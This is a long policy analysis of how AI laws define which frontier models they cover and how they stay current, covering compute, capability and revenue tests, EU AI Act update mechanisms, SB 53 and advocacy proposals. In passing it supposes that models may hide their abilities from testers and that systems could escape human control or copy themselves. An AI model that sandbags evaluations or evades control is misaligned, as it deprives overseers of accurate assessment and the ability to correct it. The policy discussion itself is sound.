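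Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold. This is a strong objection to treating every model below the threshold as safe. It is a weaker objection to using the threshold only to select models for closer examination, because selecting many low-risk models is tolerable if the examination is good.

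The EU comes closest to using its threshold this way. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that its model will meet it, so the notification can arrive before training has finished. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the stricter duties apply. If a harmless model is wrongly classified at this stage, its developer has to do some paperwork and pay legal fees, provided the Commission accepts good arguments.

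A dangerous model below the threshold is a harder case, because nobody has a reason to examine it. *Recital 111*, also in the Commission's edition, states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. It provides for designating individual models as well, which gives the EU a second way to cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent, so the accuracy of its threshold matters more.

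It is also reasonable to expect a compute threshold to catch most dangerous capabilities when they first appear, because developers have tended to reach new capabilities with their largest models first and with smaller, more efficient models later. If this pattern holds, a threshold gives officials perhaps a year to study a capability and prepare for its spread. GPT-5 shows that the most capable model doesn't always use the most computation, but it was still an expensive model from a company that regulators were already watching.

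### Scope by measured capability

A law can instead classify a model by how it performs in tests. *Article 51*, again in the Commission's edition, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. This definition keeps up with progress, but a model could in principle stop meeting it when competitors overtake it, even though it remains as dangerous as before.

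The United States adopted a narrower capability test in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licences.

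A capability test measures the danger much more directly than compute does. An efficient or distilled model that can break into the same computers as a larger one is covered even if it took little compute to train. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it. But developers can't check whether their models reach a secret threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether officials set it sensibly. The order also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

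A more general weakness is that a capability rule tends to take effect late in development, after the developer has spent most of the money, because nobody can fully test a model that does not exist yet. The tests can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A model may score low only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, and it could cross the legal threshold later when someone gives it better ones.

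The proposed ban on artificial superintelligence shows how much a law's scope can depend on a few words in its definition of capability. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of tasks. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the House bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Some people would say that today's leading models already meet the first definition, but far fewer would say that they meet the second. The bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years, and American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a definition without an agreed test would be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

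As a fallback, the bill would pause the development of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year. A developer could therefore tell whether the pause applied to it without having to define superintelligence.

### Scope by developer

Laws can also define the companies they cover. SB 53 applies some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, to every developer of a model above 10^26 operations. It places further duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois SB 315 also uses a revenue test.

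Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the test by moving its models into a small subsidiary. Revenue also roughly indicates whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company, or a laboratory funded by a government or a wealthy owner, could build a very capable model and still have too little revenue to count as large.

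A test based on research spending would address this problem, because a company has to spend the money before it can build the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggested that a law could cover companies whose spending on AI research and development reaches a set level, such as $1 billion a year. They argued that the law should address how a company manages risk across all its work, including models it uses only internally. A spending test would also still cover a company that switched from large training runs to reinforcement learning. But companies have some freedom in what they label as AI research, so regulators would also need an accounting rule for what counts.

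Wilf-Townsend sees a limit to any rule that focuses on the developer. The companies that understand models best now also control how they behave, which makes them an obvious target for regulation. If models kept learning after release, some of this control would pass to users who understand them much less. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions and a software company adapts the model, but an insurance agent's use gradually leads it to discriminate against clients. A rule about the developer's internal practices would do little about such a change.

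A pending bill in the House of Representatives combines a test of the developer with a test of the system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems. It would cover a system if training it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

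As computation gets cheaper, the amount needed to meet the cost test would rise without an amendment. If an hour on one chip cost $2 and delivered 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations, $100 million would buy 7 × 10^25 operations. The example model would cost about half that amount and fall outside the bill. If the price of computation halved, the threshold would double to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. This keeps the rule focused on expensive projects, but it makes the efficiency problem worse, because the threshold rises while the computation needed for a given capability falls.

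Since the revenue test is based on the previous year's earnings, a company could argue that an entirely new system is not covered in its first year on the market, when people know least about it. The bill also might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

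### Scope by official designation

Designation leaves the final decision to a person or an agency. In the EU, the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. The Commission can thus consider evidence that no single threshold captures, such as millions of people relying on a small model.

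Designation doesn't cover a model until an official acts, which is its weakness. The official must know that the model exists, have enough evidence to justify a decision and be willing to confront the company. A threshold is most likely to miss efficient models from little-known developers, which are also the models officials are least likely to have heard of. Designation is therefore better used to correct a threshold's mistakes than to replace the threshold.

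It also gives developers less certainty. The EU limits this problem by publishing its criteria and a list of the models it has classified. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after a refusal. Executive Order 14409 has fewer protections because its test is classified and it sets out no procedure for challenging the result. This matters little as long as participation is voluntary, but companies would have good reason to object if Congress later attached compulsory duties to the same designation.

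### How the tests fit together

When drafters combine these tests, the effect depends heavily on whether they require all of them or any one. SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for companies that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a model at 9 × 10^25 operations therefore has no duties under the law. Each added condition exempts more small companies but also creates another way for a dangerous system to fall outside the law. The EU's tests for systemic risk are alternatives, so a model that doesn't meet one can still meet another.

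A law written today could cover any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The regulator could designate other models using published criteria, and exempt a company from the stricter duties if its models proved harmless. The duties would apply from the start of training, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

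Such a law would cover the example model because of its training compute, and GPT-5 because of OpenAI's spending, even if GPT-5's compute total turned out surprisingly low. It would also cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. The regulator might need to designate a model like DeepSeek's V3, and could do so based on its public test results. A small distilled model would remain the hardest case. The regulator could designate it once someone noticed what it could do, but if its developer had already published it for anyone to download, there might be no company that could withdraw it.

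## How can a law keep up with AI after it is passed?

A definition that covers the most dangerous models this year may not cover the most dangerous ones in three years. A parliament can amend its law, but the EU took more than three years to get from the first draft of the AI Act to the final law. Drafters therefore often write laws so that they can be updated more quickly.

| Mechanism | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast |
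|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Its own assessment and advice from national experts | Drafting time plus three to six months |
| Review clause | A named body, which reports to legislators | Technical progress and experience with the law | Every one to four years, plus the time to pass an amendment |
| Alert from a scientific panel | Independent experts, then the Commission | Reasons to suspect a particular model | At any time |
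| Code of practice | Experts, companies and the EU's AI Office | Current methods of testing and protecting models | About nine months for the first code |
| Technical standard | Standards organisations | Agreement among their members | Usually years |
| Expiry date | Legislators, who must vote to renew | Whatever they choose to consider | On a date fixed in the law |
| Trigger | A body that checks whether the event has happened | A measurement defined in advance | Days or weeks |

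### Delegated acts

A delegated act lets the European Commission change specified parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must use such acts to adjust the compute threshold for systemic risk when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

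Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states and sends the finished act to Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Either can block the act but not rewrite it. At recent growth rates, the computation used for leading models would at least double in six months, so the Commission has to start this process well before a threshold becomes outdated.

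The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the list in Annex III, but only if they belong to one of the eight areas already listed, according to INNOQ's online copy of *Article 7*. A new kind of hiring tool would qualify because employment is one of those areas. A general digital assistant that gives medical advice probably would not, a gap that researchers pointed out in 2021. Adding a ninth area takes ordinary legislation, as does changing the definition of an AI system or the list of banned practices.

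### Review clauses

A review clause helps keep a law from being neglected by requiring someone to re-examine it. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act, in its original wording, requires the European Commission to assess the high-risk list and the banned practices every year. The Commission must also report by August 2028 on whether the list needs new areas and whether supervision works, and review the whole Act by August 2029. Both reports are then due every four years. The yearly assessments continue only while the Commission has the power to adopt delegated acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

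Surprisingly little of this schedule concerns advanced AI. The yearly assessment does not cover the duties on general-purpose models or the compute threshold. The 2028 reviews cover the AI Office, which supervises those models, and standards for their energy efficiency. The duties themselves have no dedicated review before the general one in 2029. Until then, an update depends on the Commission deciding that one is necessary.

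California has a narrower clause that addresses this problem more directly. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature still has to pass any change. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update the compute threshold by regulation.

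### Alerts from scientists

Scheduled reviews are too slow when a model turns out to be dangerous a week after its release. Article 90 of the AI Act therefore lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified that way. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk.

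The panel cannot demand documents itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It will probably rely on published tests, research papers and tips, which makes alerts more useful for released models than for internal ones.

The Commission is also free to do nothing after an alert, but a drafter could require it to publish a reasoned answer by a deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, has a similar rule for requests from national authorities. If they ask the AI Office to act on a system under its exclusive supervision, the Office has four months to tell them whether it will and, if not, why.

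### Codes of practice and technical standards

The Act describes many duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, in general terms. Codes and standards supply the detail, so changing them can change what companies do even if the law stays the same.

In July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a framework describing the capability levels at which it will take further precautions, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. The company must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving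 its model within five days.

The Act mentions problems of control only in its recitals. The Code requires signatories to assess these problems, and it did so without any change to the Act. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, count codes among the Act's strengths because companies can update good practice faster than legislators can update a law. They also report that the supporting texts were late. The Code came out two months after its May 2025 deadline. Technical standards for high-risk systems were delayed from August 2025 to well into 2026, and the Commission published its guidance on banned practices only two days before the bans took effect.

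Of these texts, official EU standards are the slowest to revise and have the most legal weight. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The European Union explicitly says that following a code of practice does not create this presumption, although a developer may still rely on a code that has passed an official assessment. Drafters therefore have to choose between a text that is quick to revise and one that gives companies firmer legal protection.

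### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a law, or part of one, unless legislators renew it. This forces them to reconsider rules they might otherwise leave in place out of habit. Defossez and Napier think expiry dates could keep the Act from becoming obsolete, but warn of a heavy administrative burden and a backlog like those in medicine licensing.

A law with an expiry date can also lapse by accident. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a budget dispute, despite support in both parties. Congress revived it about six weeks later. If a duty to test advanced models lapsed this way, developers could release untested models until it was renewed. Drafters can avoid this by putting the expiry date on an exemption from the duty rather than on the duty itself, so that the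 stricter rule applies if parliament is deadlocked.

### Can EU laws respond to what they monitor?

The AI Act has most of these mechanisms, but they may not work together. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) uses fourteen criteria to assess how well a law can adapt, and applies them to eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

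| Group | Criteria | Results for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data on the law's effects; real-time monitoring; machine-readable reports | Some yearly reports, for example on live biometric identification by police, but no real-time or machine-readable reporting |
| Reasons to revise | Defined indicators; a review timetable; whether review is compulsory | More indicators than most of the laws and some yearly reviews, but much discretion for the Commission |
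| Means of change | The procedure; the areas open to faster measures; the parts that can change; whether rules can tighten, loosen or both | Faster changes to annexes and technical rules, but new legislation for core definitions |
| Learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; consultation; impact assessments | The best advisory bodies and consultation of the eight, but only the Commission can start a revision |

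About three-quarters of the eight EU laws require some data collection, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Six of the laws have escape clauses, such as "where appropriate", that make revision largely optional. Only the European Commission can start a revision of any of the eight. Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". He wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups to have formal powers to start a review once a problem passes a set threshold.

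He gets two things wrong about the AI Act, and both make it look more rigid than it is. He claims that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, but Article 7 lets it remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided that overall protection does not fall. He also claims that Article 112 permits but does not require the Commission to propose amendments in response to new technology, but the wording "shall, if necessary" creates a duty. His broader point still holds in a weaker form, because the Commission itself judges what is necessary.

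The study also measures whether a law has certain mechanisms, not whether anyone uses them or whether the law improves as a result. Some of the criteria suit online platforms better than advanced AI. A platform can send regulators a continuous record of the posts it removes, but it is less obvious what a developer should send continuously about a model that is still in training. The developer could send records of incidents and computation, but these would not reveal a capability that nobody has tested for.

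Defossez and Napier trace the problem to how the Act classifies risk. They describe a customer service chatbot that needs no special compliance when it goes on the market. It continues to learn, and six months later it flags "problematic" customers and decides whom to serve first. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider first intended and has no automatic way to reclassify it later. They call the Commission's reliance on later amendments "regulatory firefighting".

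The example of sorting customers is not entirely convincing, since that use is not by itself on the high-risk list. A bank's chatbot that gradually began judging who could repay a loan would be a clearer case. The Act partly covers such changes, because a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. But a gap remains when a system's behaviour drifts without anyone deciding to change its purpose.

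Defossez and Napier praise the Act's rules on risk management, which require providers of high-risk systems to keep reassessing risks throughout a system's life. These rules can't help with a system not classified as high-risk. They discuss reclassifying systems automatically based on demonstrated capabilities, and increasing duties gradually with capability. Automatic reclassification would catch more emerging risks but make developers' obligations less predictable, while gradual duties would need a regulator able to audit systems in real time. Defossez and Napier write that the Act contains neither, but this overlooks its capability test for systemic risk and its two tiers of duties for general-purpose models.

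### Laws with conditional stages

Legislators can decide how to respond to a development in AI before it happens. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, an article in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Skladany proposes passing laws now with triggers, so that they take effect only if AI develops in a certain way. He also recommends sliding scales, which tighten or relax a duty by degrees, and decision trees, which set out different policies for different outcomes.

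In his example of a decision tree, the law could introduce extra unemployment benefits or a universal wage if AI causes large job losses, or improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grows. He prefers triggers and sliding scales for regulating the models themselves, because he assumes that AI will continue to improve. For example, access to models for medical research could become more restricted as the models get better at designing dangerous biological agents.

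Skladany argues that this would let politicians act without guessing which future will arrive, and would make them think through several. Companies would know in advance which rules would apply to them. Some developers have already made voluntary "if-then" commitments, promising particular safeguards once a model has a particular ability. He considers these insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

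The proposal is much less specific about measurement. The law would need a way to tell whether job losses came from AI or from an ordinary recession before raising benefits or taxes. For several rules on models, Skladany refers only to models becoming more powerful or reaching a predetermined benchmark, which leaves open the hardest part of writing those rules, choosing the benchmark.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying early warning signs of major changes in AI. Experts first identify the milestones on the way to such a change, then map which milestones depend on which others. A milestone that leads to many others is a good warning sign, because reaching it could make several further advances possible. The paper illustrates the method with harmful effects of language models and with progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

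The method gives officials a reason to watch a few signs closely instead of collecting every benchmark result. Cremer and Whittlestone also hoped that early warnings would give the public time to influence decisions. But the map depends on the experts' understanding, and developers may reach an ability by a route it doesn't show. An early-warning sign is therefore better suited to starting an investigation or a parliamentary debate than to automatically imposing a burdensome duty, which would need evidence more closely tied to the harm.

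### A worked trigger clause

Suppose legislators want to limit access to models that can break into computer networks without help, but don't want to burden models that can't. They could write the following clause, in which all figures are illustrative.

1. **Signal.** Before the release of each covered model, the national AI security institute tests whether it can take control of a simulated company network without human help. The developer has not seen the network.
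2. **Level.** A model meets the trigger if it succeeds in at least 6 of 20 attempts.
3. **Verification.** A second laboratory with no financial ties to the developer repeats the test within 21 days. The result is confirmed if the model again reaches the level.
4. **Deadline.** Within 30 days of confirmation, the developer must restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted users and protect the model against theft. Until then it may not release the model more widely.
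5. **Inaction.** If the second laboratory misses its deadline, the first result counts as confirmed. The duty then begins without any further decision. The regulator may suspend it once, for up to 60 days, if it publishes its reasons.

Say a model succeeds in 8 attempts on 1 March, and the second laboratory reports 7 successes on 18 March. The developer has until 17 April to comply. If the second laboratory never reports, the first result becomes final on 22 March and the developer has until 21 April.

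The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed or fail partly by luck. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent has about a 1 percent chance of at least 6 successes in 20 attempts, while a model with a true rate of 50 percent has about a 98 percent chance. If the trigger were 3 successes in 10 attempts, the weaker model would meet it about 7 percent of the time and the stronger model would miss it about 5 percent of the time. Running more attempts makes both errors rarer but costs more.

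Drafters most easily forget to plan for what happens if the government does nothing. If the duty needed a minister's signature to take effect, a government under pressure from a large company could block it by waiting. Here, the duty stays in place unless someone suspends it and explains why in public.

The clause could still fail if testers lack permission to examine and retrain a model that may be hiding its abilities. A simulated network may also be easier or harder to attack than a real one. The clause covers only hacking, so the law would need a separate signal and level for help with biological weapons.

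Legislators could take a softer approach by setting triggers for a review of the law instead of a duty on a company. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, Schrepel suggests requiring legislators to revise the law if reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs exceed set levels. Too many incidents would usually favour stricter rules, while high compliance costs would usually favour looser ones.

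### What flexibility costs

Developers plan expensive training runs long in advance. If an agency lowers a threshold during one, a company may have to add tests and security measures it did not budget for. A transition period helps, but exempting every run already under way could leave out the models that prompted the change. A published threshold causes less uncertainty than an agency's open-ended discretion, since the company can at least estimate whether its model will reach it.

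Flexible rules also move power from parliaments to agencies. Even setting a compute threshold involves a judgement about acceptable risk and about which companies should bear the cost. The EU limits this shift by letting Parliament and the Council veto delegated acts or revoke the power to adopt them. But neither can insist on a different threshold, and the public is less likely to notice a delegated act than a new law.

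American federal agencies face an additional limit because the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress can't foresee every question and will leave gaps.

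Suppose Congress required tests of "frontier models" without defining the term, and an agency later applied it to small distilled models. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have asked whether the agency's reading was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in 2024, a court would ask whether it was the best reading. Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details. A statute that must keep up with AI should therefore name the agency, the definition it may change, and the evidence it must consider. *Loper Bright* does not directly limit the powers California could give its own department, because state agencies depend on state law.

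### The EU amendments of 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to make it easier to apply. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready and some countries had not yet set up their authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

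The EU changed its law in about eight months through the ordinary legislative procedure, which is strong evidence that it can respond as well as monitor. It acted because a deadline was approaching and many governments and companies wanted relief. A proposal to tighten duties on powerful developers might move more slowly.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. This gave companies more certainty and removed the Commission's influence over the timing. However, the duties could again come due before the standards are ready, which would renew the pressure to postpone them.

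There was a reasonable case for delay, since companies would otherwise have faced duties without an agreed way to meet them. But a type of system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The extra sixteen months allow more hiring and credit-scoring tools to qualify for this exception. Schrepel had warned in The Regulatory Review that a pause would leave the Act's design flaws in place. The exception is a further problem because it covers systems that the law was written to improve.

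Several other changes loosened the Act. Companies must now take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether some systems are high-risk. The Commission gained a delegated power to limit duties for AI in certain products where other EU laws give equivalent protection. Its use of this power must not lower overall protection, but it can use the power only to reduce duties under the Act.

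The same amendments tightened the Act elsewhere. From December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission's proposal had not included these bans. In May, Defossez and Napier had criticised the Act for failing to ban AI repeatedly used to create such content, which was one of the most serious gaps they identified. Legislators closed it within about two months, but through the kind of reactive amendment Defossez and Napier had predicted.

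The bans can also keep up with technology without a delegated act or review. They cover a system that was not designed to produce such material if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and its provider has not taken adequate precautions. The European Union explains that precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. As filters and training methods improve, providers will have to do more to comply, even if nobody amends the law. If companies and regulators disagree about what the state of the art is, courts will have to decide.

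## What do advocacy groups ask for, and what have they obtained?

Governments usually invite comments before they finish a strategy, standard or law, and groups worried about advanced AI have responded to many of these invitations. Since 2021 their requests have grown from extra sentences in voluntary guidance to mandatory off-switches and limits on what companies may build. Governments have accepted some of the milder requests and few of the others, and it is often unclear whether the groups influenced the result.

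### Who is asking

The Future of Life Institute, which also lobbied on the EU AI Act, has one of the longest advocacy records. It commented on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that NIST, the American measurement agency, was preparing (Brown, 2021). Four years later, when the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan, the institute submitted *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an American safety research organisation, also responded and published a summary, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

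Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) advised British ministers in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a few months before the Bletchley summit. They worked with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks. The most urgent of these texts, *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), tells Canada's federal leaders that they may have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place. It was published by AI Governance & Safety Canada, a non-profit founded by Tessari L'Allié.

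The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. The federation drew up the policy options itself and did not ask participants to endorse them.

These groups are connected. The Future of Life Institute co-hosted and paid for the forum at the Capitol. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, also signed comments that Berkeley researchers sent to NIST, and Van Beek cites Hendrycks's research. A request that appears in several of these texts is therefore weaker evidence of broad agreement than it would be if the texts were unconnected.

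The table lists their main recommendations. A dash means that a request is not among them.

| Request | Brown and Van Beek | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Janjeva and colleagues | Tessari L’Allié | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of advanced risks | Catastrophic and existential risks in NIST's framework | – | Policies for both known harms and future risks | AGI as a top government priority | Definitions based on capabilities |
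| Public expertise and testing | Regular contact with developers; possibly a White House office | Intelligence on foreign AI projects | Measurement of trends; support for AI assurance | A task force chaired by the prime minister | Independent testing; a coordination hub |
| Reporting | Incident reports within 72 hours; a whistleblower programme | Stronger duties for frontier developers | Reports on models; analysis of incidents | – | Trusted channels with developers |
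| Tests or licences | Renewable licences for large chip clusters | Licences for export-controlled chips | Assessments before release; a study of licensing | – | Standards for high-risk security uses |
| Liability | – | – | A study of liability | – | – |
| Security | Export controls on dangerous models; chip location | Compulsory chip location checks | – | Stronger cyber defences | – |
| Emergency plans | An alert and response system | – | – | Plans for attacks and lost tax income | Wargames and contingency plans |
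| Limits or pauses | A moratorium on systems that could escape control; off-switches | Deterrence of rivals' high-risk projects | No autonomous agents in some critical functions | Talks on a global pause; bans on unacceptable capabilities | – |
| International agreements | – | – | Shared standards in high-risk areas | A summit on AGI | Coordination with allies |

### How the requests would work

Advocacy groups often start by asking for a risk to be recognised in an official text, because this requires almost nothing of a government. Recognition gives officials a reason to treat the risk as part of their job. Brown asked NIST to cover effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". He meant this to include superintelligence but also systems such as a recommendation algorithm that radicalises 0.1 percent of its users. A company that tests the algorithm on a thousand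 people would expect one case and might dismiss it. With 100 million users, the same rate would affect 100,000 people.

A government with its own experts could check what developers claim. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after the September 2001 attacks to combine what different agencies knew. Tessari L'Allié wants the Canadian prime minister to chair a permanent task force on AGI and to reconsider the priority of other work that AGI would disrupt. This would get every department's attention, but the proposal depends heavily on the short timelines he takes from AI companies. If those timelines are wrong, the government will have neglected other problems for little benefit.

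The Future of Life Institute first asked for voluntary incident reporting and later for compulsory reporting. In 2021 Brown proposed a confidential, anonymised database to which companies could submit incidents without damaging their reputations. In 2025 Van Beek proposed requiring companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including the systems affected, the likely consequences and what they had done in response. A government could reasonably have both, since anonymity encourages companies to admit small failures that others can learn from, and a deadline helps the government respond to large ones.

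Developers who must test a model before release still decide whether to release it, whereas under licensing the government decides. Janjeva and colleagues asked for impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, but on licensing they advised ministers only to explore the idea. Licensing lets a regulator block a dangerous release, provided it has the skill to recognise one. It also tends to favour large companies, which can more easily wait for permission.

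Van Beek proposes attaching licences to hardware instead. Large clusters of advanced chips would need regular renewal signals from authorised servers and would shut down without them. This would work even against a company that ignored the regulator, but a fault in those servers or an attack on them could also disable legitimate data centres.

Liability makes developers pay for damage their systems cause, which gives them a reason to find dangers that no regulator has thought of. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents, but probably not with the worst ones, which no insurer could cover.

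Security requests aim to keep chips and models away from people who would misuse them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants advanced chips to have location verification. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because the network may just be busy. Van Beek says export controls on dangerous models should not exempt open models, which anyone can download.

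Some proposals call for emergency plans in case some of these measures fail. The forum report recommends exercises on loss of control, military escalation and misuse by terrorists. Tessari L'Allié also wants Canada to prepare for a sharp fall in income tax if AI replaces many workers, which would be a problem more for the finance ministry than for the security services.

The most demanding requests would limit what companies may build. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Van Beek proposed a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, such as those able to improve or copy themselves. Under the same proposal, advanced systems would need an off-switch that stops them automatically when they behave dangerously, and a person would have to restart them. In October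 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

A national ban would not bind foreign developers, and the groups disagree about how to deal with them. Tessari L'Allié argues that every responsible path requires a global deal. He thinks Canada could broker one because it is unlikely to build AGI first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts more weight on deterrence, and wants the United States to develop offensive cyber capabilities that would discourage rivals from high-risk AI projects. This approach does not require a treaty, but it depends on reliable information about secret projects, and a mistake could start the kind of conflict that Tessari L'Allié lists among the dangers of AGI.

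### Groups that ask for something else

Some groups think governments should reject most of these requests. The Alliance for the Future, an American organisation that favours rapid AI development, argues in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) that people have predicted disaster from many new technologies that went on to improve human welfare. It blames rigid, fear-driven rules for decades of near-stagnation in American nuclear power. It wants the law to punish criminals who misuse AI and leave the technology alone, just as the law forbids drunk driving but not cars. It also wants Congress to override harmful state AI laws, and it opposes treaties that would restrict American developers.

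The warning about nuclear power deserves attention, because safety rules can do a lot of harm that nobody sees, such as when companies never build power stations. The comparison with cars is weaker, because American law punishes drunk drivers but since the 1960s has also set safety standards for cars and allowed the government to order recalls. Punishment also deters less when the harm is irreversible or when nobody intended it.

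The Alliance dismisses much safety research as "rigged experiments", without naming any. Its better argument was that in March 2025 there was little real-world experience to base broad rules on. The 2026 breaches have provided some, at least for rules on securing tests and reporting incidents.

Other groups want stricter rules than governments have adopted, but for different reasons. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, proposed "Zero Trust AI Governance" with Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. They wanted authorities to enforce existing laws immediately, legislators to write simple prohibitions, and companies to prove that their systems are not harmful. In July 2025 a coalition of more than 90 organisations, including AI Now, answered the White House with a "People's AI Action Plan" centred on workers, communities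 and the public interest.

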